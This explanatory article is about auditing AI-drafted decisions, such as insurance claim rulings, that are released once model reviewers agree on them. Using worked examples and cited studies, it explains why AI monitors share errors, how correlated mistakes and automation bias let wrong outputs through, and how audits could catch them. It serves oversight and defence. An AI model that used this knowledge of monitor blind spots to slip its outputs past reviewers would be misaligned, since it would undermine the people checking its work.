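# Auditing AI outputs in regulated sectors after model reviewers have agreed on them

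## Checks before release and audits after it

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies increasingly have one AI model draft an output, such as a claim decision or a letter to a patient, and have other models check it. If the checking models agree that the draft is right, the organisation releases it without a person reading it first. In an output audit, people who took no part in that work later check a sample of the released outputs to judge how much was wrong. The methods mostly come from older audits in the same sectors, where people checked other people's work. It is an open question whether those methods can catch an error that several models all miss.

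### An insurer with two model reviewers

An imaginary health insurer uses a model to draft 100,000 claim decisions a month. The model gets 95,000 right and 5,000 (5%) wrong, for example by refusing treatment that the policy covers or paying for treatment that it excludes. Two model reviewers, which are AI models that accept or flag another model's output, then read every draft. Each accepts 1,000 (20%) of the wrong drafts, and 91,200 of the correct drafts get past both. A member of the claims staff decides any claim whose draft either reviewer flags, and the example assumes that this person is always correct. The insurer releases all other decisions as drafted.

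The agreed set is the outputs that every model reviewer accepts and that go out without human review. In this example, it contains the 91,200 correct decisions plus any wrong ones that both reviewers missed, a number that can't be calculated from the inputs above. The reviewers might miss the same 1,000 claims, or they might miss entirely different ones, in which case one always flags what the other lets through and no wrong decision goes out. A wrong output that every model reviewer accepts is a shared error, and the joint miss rate is the percentage of all wrong outputs that are shared errors. Here it can be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how much the two reviewers' mistakes fall on the same cases (their error correlation).

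The insurer cannot tell from its own records how many wrong drafts are in the agreed set. Its staff see between 7,800 and 8,800 flagged drafts a month, of which 3,800 are correct, and from their decisions the insurer learns exactly how many wrong drafts the reviewers caught. For the agreed set, it knows only the total, which is between 91,200 and 92,200 drafts. The two reviewers gave the same verdict on every claim in that set, so counting verdicts will not separate correct decisions from wrong ones. Customer appeals will help a little, but a customer whose claim was overpaid has no reason to appeal.

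### In-line verification and output audit

The reviewers and the claims staff do in-line verification, which means checking each output before it goes out or takes effect. An output audit is a later review of a sample of released outputs by people independent of those who produced and checked them.

| | In-line verification | Output audit |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the insurer sends the decision | Weeks or months afterwards |
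| Who | Model reviewers and staff inside the claims process | People with no part in drafting, checking or running that process |
| What they examine | Each draft | A population of released decisions, through a sample |
| What they produce | A decision to release, change or hold one draft | An estimate of the residual error rate (the share of released outputs that are wrong) and findings about the errors |

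Only in-line verification can stop a wrong refusal from reaching the patient. By the time an auditor opens the file, the patient may have gone without the treatment or paid for it. But the auditor may have better evidence than the reviewers did, because the hospital may have corrected its records or an appeal may have brought out a missing document. The auditor can also spend an hour on a claim that the reviewers cleared in seconds, since nobody is waiting for the answer. Because each claim can take that long, auditors read only a sample. If they read 500 decisions from the agreed set, they leave more than 90,000 unread, and the patients in those cases benefit only if the insurer acts on what the auditors find.

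People who work on AI use the word "audit" for many other things. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), looked to financial auditing as a model for AI. One recommendation it drew from public comments was that auditors should disclose their terms of engagement and their method, because AI audits take many forms and answer different questions. The definition used here is narrower, and requires a review to be independent and to take place after the decisions are released. A claims department that runs a third model over last month's decisions is checking itself, so its review is not an audit. Nor is it an audit when an outside physician reads every refusal before it goes out, because that is in-line verification.

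### The same division in clinical trials and accounting

Regulated sectors separated checks before release from audits after it long before they used models to draft anything. In clinical trials, the division appears in the good clinical practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree common rules. ICH first approved the guideline in 1996, and the current text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The guideline makes the sponsor, the company or institution that takes responsibility for a trial, answerable for both quality control and quality assurance.

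Monitoring is one of the main forms of quality control. Monitors look after the participants' safety and the reliability of the results during the trial. They compare reported data with the patients' source records, tell the investigators about entry errors, and make sure these are corrected. They may not take part in the clinical conduct of the trial at the site they monitor. The sponsor's audit, by contrast, is "independent of and separate from routine monitoring or quality control functions". It evaluates whether the sponsor's processes are appropriate to ensure compliance with the trial protocol and the rules. The auditors must be independent of whatever they audit, and regulators should not routinely ask for their reports, to preserve "the independence and value of the audit function".

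Clinical trials are a good precedent for who does the work, but a weaker one for when. Monitors do not release outputs one by one, and they may also work from samples, so sampling alone does not turn a check into an audit. The sponsor sets the frequency of audits, which can take place before the trial ends. The auditors differ from the monitors because they are independent of both the monitors and the clinical staff. An insurer that wanted the same separation would need auditors who report neither to the people running the drafting model nor to the people running the reviewers.

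The guideline also describes what an audit examines in two slightly different ways. The passage on purpose concerns processes, while the European Medicines Agency's glossary entry includes whether data were "recorded, analysed and accurately reported". An output audit is closer to the glossary entry because it checks whether the released decisions were right and examines the process mainly to explain those that were not.

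Accounting has a much more clearly defined check before release. The terms can be confusing because the product being checked is itself an audit, an accounting firm's report on a company's financial statements. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, writes the rules for the check before release and carries out the review afterwards.

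Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, an engagement quality reviewer evaluates the audit team's significant judgments before the firm releases its report. The reviewer is a partner or someone of equivalent standing, may come from outside the firm, and generally cannot have led either of the two preceding audits of the same company. The reviewer talks to the team and reads its documentation but must not make decisions for it. The reviewer may approve the report only if, after exercising due professional care, they know of no significant deficiency, such as the team's failure to gather sufficient evidence. The firm may not let its client use the report until the reviewer approves it. Amendments to parts of the standard take effect on 15 December 2026 but do not change this release rule.

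That is in-line verification with people in place of the model reviewers, and it has the same basic limitation. A reviewer who approves a report is saying they found nothing seriously wrong. If the team and the reviewer both missed the same problem, the approval looks the same as any other.

The PCAOB inspects audits after they are completed. Under its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors make yearly visits to firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and visit most smaller firms at least once every three years. They pick audits partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. They read the audit team's working papers, interview its members and put suspected deficiencies to the firm in writing before the board decides what goes into its report. These procedures may soon change. Cohn (2026) reported in June, in *PCAOB chair plans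 to overhaul inspections*, that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, intends to revamp the programme.

Inspection resembles an output audit more closely than anything in the clinical-trial guideline does, but it falls short in two respects. First, it does not produce an error rate. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that the board selects most audits because it believes they carry a heightened risk of misstatement, so the share of deficient audits among those inspected is a poor guide to the share among all audits. The second seems more serious for anyone designing an audit of AI outputs. Inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company has made public, without direct access to the company's management or books. The PCAOB concedes that it often cannot conclude whether the financial statements were wrong, though inspectors can judge whether the auditor had enough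 evidence at the time.

Auditors at the insurer would have the same problem if they read only the file that the drafting model had read. They could establish that a refusal followed from its documents, but they might need a scan that nobody had attached to tell whether the patient's condition met the terms of the policy.

### Who counts as independent

Organisations usually divide these roles internally using the three lines model. Britain's Financial Services Authority noted as early as 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026). Most organisations now cite the version from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. In its 2020 position paper, the IIA assigned a role to each line. Operations (the first line) deliver the product or service and manage its risks. Risk control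 (the second line) consists of specialists, in compliance or quality assurance for example, who support, monitor and challenge operations. Internal audit (the third line) gives independent assurance and advice to management and to the governing body, usually a board. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page records that a new statement replaced the paper on 8 July 2026. The new statement keeps the core structure, according to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

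The IIA said that all the roles operate at the same time, although the numbering of the lines suggests that work passes from one to the next. The model therefore has little bearing on which checks belong before release and which after. It does help decide who may call themselves independent. According to the paper, risk control is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines, because its advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. Internal auditors answer to the governing body, have free access to people and data, make no management decisions, and decline to give assurance on activities for which they are or recently were responsible.

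In the insurer's case, the drafting model, both model reviewers and the claims staff belong to operations. Risk control includes a compliance team that sets how strict the reviewers should be and monitors how many drafts they flag. Buying a third reviewer from a different vendor would give operations another check but would not create another line. If the internal auditors wrote the reviewers' instructions last spring, someone else should audit the results.

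All of this concerns independence within the organisation, meaning who reports to whom and who has a stake in the answer. A separate question is whether the auditor and the reviewers make mistakes on the same cases. An internal audit department could meet all of the IIA's conditions and still accept the same wrong refusals if it re-read a sample of claims with a model much like the ones that cleared them. This is plausible, since the IIA's newsletter *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) lists among the benefits of AI that it can help determine whether evidence supports audit conclusions. The newsletter also quotes a professional standard that requires heads of internal audit to consider relying on the work of other assurance providers. Such reliance is sensible in most settings, but for the agreed set it would be circular, because the auditors are there to test whether the reviewers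 were right to accept those outputs.

### Validation, monitoring and certificates

An insurer may already validate its models, monitor them and hold a certificate for how it manages them, and its board might reasonably suppose that this is enough. Banking supervisors have defined these terms most carefully. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI, so only its definitions are useful here.

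Validation evaluates whether a model performs as expected, and generally comes before the model's first use. The insurer might run its drafting model and both reviewers on 2,000 old claims with settled answers to see how the system does on those claims. An output audit examines the decisions that customers received in a given month, such as March, under the policy wording and model versions in use that month.

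Monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected as products, clients and data change. Suppose the number of flagged drafts drops from 8,300 a month to 6,000. The drafting model may have improved, or the reviewers may have started to let more wrong drafts through. A chart of flags looks the same in both cases, so someone has to read unflagged claims to find out which happened.

The guidance's closest equivalent to an output audit is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. This works well for a loan, because the borrower repays or defaults. A refused claim often produces no such event, so someone has to work out what the right decision would have been, using a procedure that auditors call a reference standard. The agencies also hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers sit in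 the organisation, but an output audit needs both rigour and organisational separation.

An organisation can have an internal audit department and still not audit its AI outputs. According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors evaluate whether a bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective, and generally do not repeat the validation work. Auditors who took that approach at the insurer would check that staff had tested and monitored the models as company policy required, but might never examine a claim. A management-system certificate provides even less information about outputs, because it certifies that an organisation's procedures meet a standard. The insurer could hold one in a month when it sent out 1,000 wrong decisions.

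## How in-line verification decides what is released

### One claim through the process

Suppose a customer of the insurer claims for an MRI scan of her knee. The drafting model reads the claim form, the doctor's referral and the policy. It drafts a refusal, because the policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan and the file mentions none. Both model reviewers then read the draft and the same documents, and the refusal goes out unless one of them flags it for the claims staff.

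A reviewer can return a score as well as a verdict. One way to get a score is to ask the reviewer whether the draft is right and measure the probability it gives to "yes" before it generates any text. Drafts that score 99% and 55% may both be accepted, but a claims manager with time to read only one should read the second. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of a model that grades answers to patients' questions about surgery, proposes a similar use in hospitals, where the model would pick out the answers people should look at first. It also warns that using one model to check another can introduce correlated errors.

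The insurer could also have the model retry a flagged claim before involving a person. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested this on school maths problems by taking five new answers to each problem and keeping the most common one. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the method corrected 120 wrong answers across 1,308 problems but made 28 right answers wrong. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, which initially made fewer mistakes, it corrected 19 and made 7 wrong. A low score suggests that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show that another attempt will be better, so the insurer would need to put redrafted claims through the reviewers again.

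The last step is to keep a log. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposes in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that firms keep audit trails of AI agents' transactions and document the agents' steps. The proposals are not binding. For the knee claim, a useful log would hold the documents that the models read, the draft, each verdict and score, the release rule, and the versions of the models and their instructions. Without the versions, an auditor who found three months later that the refusal was wrong could not tell whether the same model reviewers were still clearing claims.

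### Unanimous, majority and threshold rules

The insurer requires unanimous acceptance, so one flag stops a draft. If it bought a third reviewer, it could keep that rule or release any draft that at least two of the three accept. The table compares these options, with a single reviewer for reference. It assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of the wrong drafts, flags about 2% of the correct ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

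| Release a draft if | Drafts staff read | Decisions released unread | Wrong decisions among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer accepts it | 5,920 | 94,080 | 1,000 | 1.06% |
| Both of two accept it | 8,600 | 91,400 | 200 | 0.22% |
| At least two of three accept it | 4,590 | 95,410 | 520 | 0.55% |
| All three accept it | 10,600 | 89,400 | 40 | 0.04% |

A majority of three makes fewer errors than a single reviewer and leaves less work for staff. Compared with the insurer's present rule, it roughly halves the reading but lets through more than twice as many wrong decisions. The choice depends on what a wrong decision costs and how many claims staff the insurer can hire. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three miss the same 1,000 drafts, every rule in the table releases 1,000 wrong decisions.

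The majority rule also wastes information. Each month it would release about 6,010 drafts that one reviewer had objected to, and 480 of them would be wrong. That 8% error rate is higher than the 5% rate for unchecked drafts. These drafts are not in the agreed set, because one reviewer flagged them, and the insurer could easily find them in its log. An insurer that adopts a majority rule to save staff time should probably use some of that time to check these drafts.

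A threshold rule uses scores instead of verdicts. The insurer can fix the cut-off, for example by releasing every draft that scores above 0.9. Staff workload then depends on the scores, and a new version of a reviewer that scores everything slightly lower could suddenly double it. Or the insurer can fix the workload by having staff read the lowest-scoring 5% of drafts each month. Only the order of the scores then matters, as Gulati and Wunder point out, so a reviewer's general overconfidence makes no difference. But the share staff read doesn't grow when errors become more common. If the drafting model started getting 10% of claims wrong, staff reading 5% would miss at least half the errors even with a perfect ranking.

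With two reviewers, the insurer also has to combine their scores. Taking the lower score works much like a unanimous rule, since either reviewer can stop a draft. If the insurer takes the average, a confident reviewer can outweigh a doubtful one.

### The error rate among released decisions

Gulati and Wunder give an identity for the error rate among outputs that nobody reviews:

residual error rate = initial error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) ÷ (1 − share reviewed)

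Multiplying the initial error rate by the share of errors missed gives the fraction of all outputs that are still wrong. Dividing that by the share of outputs that people did not review gives the error rate among outputs released unread.

For the insurer, the initial error rate is 5%. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, both accept 20% × 20% = 4% of the 5,000 wrong drafts, or 200, and at least one catches the other 96%. Staff review the 4,800 wrong and 3,800 correct drafts that the reviewers flag, or 8.6% of the total. The residual error rate is therefore 5% × 0.04 ÷ 0.914 = 0.22%, or 200 wrong decisions among 91,400. If the reviewers are individually just as accurate but miss the same 1,000 drafts, they catch only 80% of the errors, staff review 7.8% of drafts, and the residual error rate is 1.08%.

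Under this identity, the share of errors caught determines the residual error rate once the initial error rate and the amount of review are known. A vendor that advertises both the share caught and the residual rate is therefore reporting the same result twice. Applying a residual rate from one line of business to another is also risky, because the initial error rates may differ. If 20% of the drafts on dental claims were wrong, for example, the same two independent reviewers would still catch 96% of the errors, but about 1% of the released decisions would be wrong.

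### Choosing what people read

Staff time is limited, so the drafts that staff read should be the ones that are wrong. Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for picking those drafts. They gave three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B) school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. One score was the probability of "yes" when each model judged its own answer. The other came from a probe, a small classifier they trained on thousands of marked answers to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was right. They counted how many of the wrong answers each score placed in the bottom 5%.

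The probe caught more errors than the model's own score in all six combinations of model and dataset. The gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. It was largest for Gemma on GSM8K, where the probe caught 48.7% of the errors and the model's own score caught 26.3%. By the identity, that cuts the error rate among unreviewed answers from 4.7% to 3.3%.

Llama got 49.4% of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewers who read only 5% of its answers could not find much more than 10% of the errors. The probe caught 10.1% of them, against 8.0% for the model's own score, and almost every answer the probe selected was wrong. The unreviewed answers were still 47% wrong because the review budget was far too small for any score to fix this.

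A common measure of such scores is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On GSM8K, Qwen's own score had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 against 0.858, a difference that could be due to chance), but when 5% of answers were reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC reflects the average share of errors caught across all review rates from 0% to 100%. An insurer whose staff can read 5% of drafts should therefore ask for results at that rate.

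When the researchers trained the probe on one dataset and used it on the other, its AUROC was 0.040 to 0.270 lower than that of a probe trained on the target data in all six cases. The largest drop was from 0.865 to 0.595, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's own score, which needs no training, did better than the transferred probe in five of the six cases. The researchers changed the models' numerical precision and maximum answer length along with the dataset, so they can't say how much of the loss came from the new problems. Insurers also change several things at once. For example, a new model version might arrive in the same month as new policy wording. After each such change, the insurer would need freshly marked claims to find out whether the probe still worked.

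I don't expect the exact figures to carry over to an insurer's claims, because they come from small models and problems with definite answers. More importantly, each model judged its own work, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a second model would catch what the first one missed. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the probe tracks the truth or only the model's own view of it. If it tracks the model's view, it would also give a high score to an answer that the model confidently gets wrong.

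### What the flagged cases leave out

To use the identity, an organisation needs to know the total number of wrong drafts. Gulati and Wunder knew it because their maths problems came with answers. The insurer knows only that its reviewers caught 4,800 errors, which could be 96% of the total or 80%.

The overlap between the two reviewers' flags can be used to estimate the total number of wrong drafts if the reviewers' errors are independent. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If 5,000 drafts are wrong and each reviewer flags 4,000 of them, with 3,200 flagged by both, the estimate is correct at 4,000 × 4,000 ÷ 3,200 = 5,000. But if both reviewers miss the same 1,000 drafts, they also flag the same 4,000, and the estimate falls to 4,000 × 4,000 ÷ 4,000 = 4,000.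 The insurer would then conclude that it had caught every error, although it had sent out 1,000 wrong drafts that month.

People who see only flagged cases also get a lopsided view of the reviewers. The claims staff handle 3,800 needless flags a month and will reasonably complain about them, but they never see a draft that both reviewers wrongly accepted. If the insurer tunes the reviewers on this feedback, the reviewers will tend to become more lenient, and the drop in flags will look like progress. The Financial Stability Board recommends tracking when people override an AI system and using the patterns to improve it. This is sensible, but people can override only what they read. In the same report, the Board suggests periodic spot-checks of generative AI outputs, which would cover the agreed set if the insurer included a random sample from that set.

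### Does it help to have a person approve everything?

A person could sign off on every decision, including those both reviewers accepted. The main difficulty with this remedy is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong AI advice in a randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 and earlier as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic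 reasoning, against 84.9% in the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, by an adjusted 18 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If physicians did worse only on the other three, their loss on those cases was roughly twice the average.

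The trial isn't a direct test of sign-off, because the physicians were making a diagnosis rather than approving a finished one, and half the advice in the treatment group was wrong. If the reviewers were independent, a person signing off the decisions they agreed on would meet about one wrong decision in 460, and might naturally stop looking after a few hundred correct ones. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, did let trust build up first. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

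Giving reasons with each decision may not help much. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from following it. People also defer more when an output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. That is a concern for insurance, where checking a refusal may mean comparing a long policy with a long medical file.

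In a second, more encouraging trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others. This is good evidence for showing people other models' ratings when the models disagree. In the agreed set, though, the reviewers have all accepted the draft, so a traffic light based on their ratings would be green for every error they all missed.

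Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that clinicians make their own judgment before or in parallel with the model, because agreement between the two may be "shared success or shared failure". This should work better than asking someone to approve a draft, but it takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, the 91,400 claims in the agreed set would take about 15,200 hours a month, or roughly 95 full-time staff. The 8,600 flagged claims would need about nine staff.

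Some regulators doubt that sign-off is the right control. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process instead. The following month, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a forum of central bankers that firms probably could not count on a person to check everything an AI agent does, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

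Banks and insurers made a similar point to the Bank of England at three roundtables in late 2025, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the outcomes of AI systems (Bank of England, 2026). But firms also save money if they don't have to pay people to approve everything.

The case for sign-off is still fairly strong for decisions like the knee claim. The Financial Stability Board's June report kept it as an option for situations where accuracy matters more than speed, and gave the approval of a health insurance claim as an example. A person can do things that the reviewers cannot, such as phoning the doctor and learning that the customer finished her physiotherapy in March. People may also make different mistakes from models. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than the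 models' errors differed from each other. A person who catches a wrong refusal can also stop it before the customer goes without her scan.

But people sometimes change correct decisions. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes research in which adding a person to double-check an AI system lowered performance on tasks where the AI alone had outperformed humans. Suppose the insurer's staff are no longer always right and catch 30% of the wrong decisions when they sign off the agreed set. With independent reviewers, staff correct 60 of the 200 wrong decisions, but they add more errors than they remove if they spoil more than one in 1,520 of the 91,200 correct ones. If the reviewers all missed the same 1,000 wrong drafts, staff would correct 300, and they would add more errors than they removed only if they spoiled more than one in 304 correct decisions. Sign-off therefore helps most when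 the reviewers share many errors, but the insurer cannot tell from its flagged cases whether they do.

An insurer that does require sign-off should test whether it works. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating people who consistently approve what an AI agent recommends, but this will reveal very little in the agreed set. It has 200 errors among 91,400 decisions, so someone who caught every error would still approve 99.8%, close to the 100% approved by someone who read nothing. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* proposes a better method for clinics, recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The insurer could do the same on a few hundred claims a month, provided someone else establishes the right decisions.

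## Why model reviewers miss the same errors

### The joint miss rate

The insurer sends out 200 wrong decisions a month if its two model reviewers make mistakes independently, and 1,000 if they always miss the same drafts. With a real pair of reviewers, the number falls between these extremes, and the higher their error correlation, the closer it is to 1,000.

To see how, take only the wrong drafts, and give each reviewer a 1 for every draft it misses and a 0 for every draft it flags. A reviewer's average score is its miss rate, p₁ for the first reviewer and p₂ for the second. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss the draft, so the average product is the joint miss rate. That average equals p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of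 √(p(1 − p)). So:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this standard result to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. The first term is the overlap that independent reviewers would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, the formula gives 4% + 16% × ρ.

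| Error correlation | Joint miss rate | Wrong decisions released | Residual error rate | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 200 | 0.22% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 280 | 0.31% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 440 | 0.48% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 600 | 0.65% | 40% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1,000 | 1.08% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, from 200 to 440. The claims staff would hardly notice, because the number of flagged drafts they read each month would fall only from 8,600 to 8,360.

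The share of wrong drafts that both reviewers miss can't exceed the better reviewer's own miss rate, min(p₁, p₂). If the miss rates differ, the pair reaches that limit at a correlation below 1. Suppose one reviewer misses 20% of wrong drafts and the other 5%. At a correlation of about 0.46, the first reviewer misses everything the second one misses, so the insurer gains nothing by running the first. If a vendor quotes a correlation without the two miss rates, the insurer can't work out how often both reviewers will miss a wrong draft.

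### How alike models' mistakes are

The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. It also covers 20 models' ratings of how well CVs matched job descriptions. When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

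The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate. Gorbett and colleagues cite the same study as finding that, across all questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% on HELM and 17.7% on Hugging Face.

The difference matters for how the insurer sets up its reviewers. A reviewer that can only accept or flag a draft misses the error whenever it accepts a wrong draft. If the second model instead calculated the payment without seeing the draft, two wrong amounts would usually differ, and the claim would go to the staff. By HELM's figure, though, the models would still agree on many errors.

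More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeded what independent models of the same accuracy would show. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The excess agreement rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets, even after they accounted for which company made each model.

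Both studies used models that are now old. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer ones in September and October, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. All five graded the same work, which humans had already graded, such as chemistry answers and chatbots' replies to health questions. Of the errors each decision model made most confidently, the language models repeated 96.0% for one and 86.5% for the other. If the mistakes were independent, they would have repeated about half. The vendors' more expensive models repeated these errors too.

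These figures probably overstate the overlap across all errors, because the researchers selected the most confident ones. Some of the "errors" may also reflect a shared tendency to mark more strictly than people do. Even so, the result gives an insurer reason to doubt that a larger model will catch a cheap reviewer's confident mistakes.

To use the formula, the insurer needs a correlation measured only on wrong outputs. Gorbett and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They found an average correlation of 0.25 between the yes-or-no verdicts of 15 open models on false claims. Other recent studies count errors on all questions and mostly report average correlations between 0.25 and 0.5. If the correlation between the insurer's reviewers fell in that range, the insurer would send out 400 to 600 wrong decisions a month.

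### Why the mistakes coincide

Some claims are harder to check than others, and this alone makes reviewers' errors correlated. Suppose 4,000 of the wrong drafts are easy to spot and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while 1,000 are hard and each reviewer misses 60%. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. Even if the reviewers' errors are independent within each group, both reviewers miss the same 40 easy drafts and 360 hard ones. Those 400 shared misses correspond to a correlation of 0.25.

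Programmers who work separately can also make the same errors. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output most versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently.

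How hard people find a case explains little of the overlap between models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared a panel of nine models with simulated judges that voted independently. The real panel was 22 percentage points less accurate, and differences in how much people disagreed about each item accounted for only 7% of that gap, or 14% with a finer grading of difficulty. Goel and colleagues likewise found models only slightly more alike on harder questions. The insurer therefore can't find the errors its models share by asking the claims staff which cases look hard.

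A second cause is that the claim file can lack relevant evidence. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model judge misses defects when the evidence for them lies outside what it can see. In the knee claim, the file doesn't mention the customer's physiotherapy, so any competent reviewer that reads only the file will accept the refusal, even if it comes from another vendor or is a much better model. The paper also found that a judge without the relevant evidence introduces new defects, so automatically redrafting from reviewers' comments can make the draft worse.

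Models also have common origins. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, when two models both erred, they were 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if the same company had made them, and 8 points more likely if they shared a base architecture. Buyers can't always see these connections. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

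The reviewers may resemble the drafting model as well as each other. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This raises p₁ and p₂ themselves in the formula. A reviewer that misses 20% of wrong drafts in general might miss 30% of those from a closely related model, and two such reviewers would jointly miss 9% even if their errors were otherwise independent.

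The last cause is the easiest to fix. Models that accept claims too readily will often accept the same false ones. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims at the default cut-off. When the researchers raised the cut-offs so that each model accepted fewer claims, the figure fell to 13.3%. However, stricter reviewers would also flag more of the insurer's correct drafts.

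### What more reviewers add

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct. He then worked out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

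The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 independent votes.

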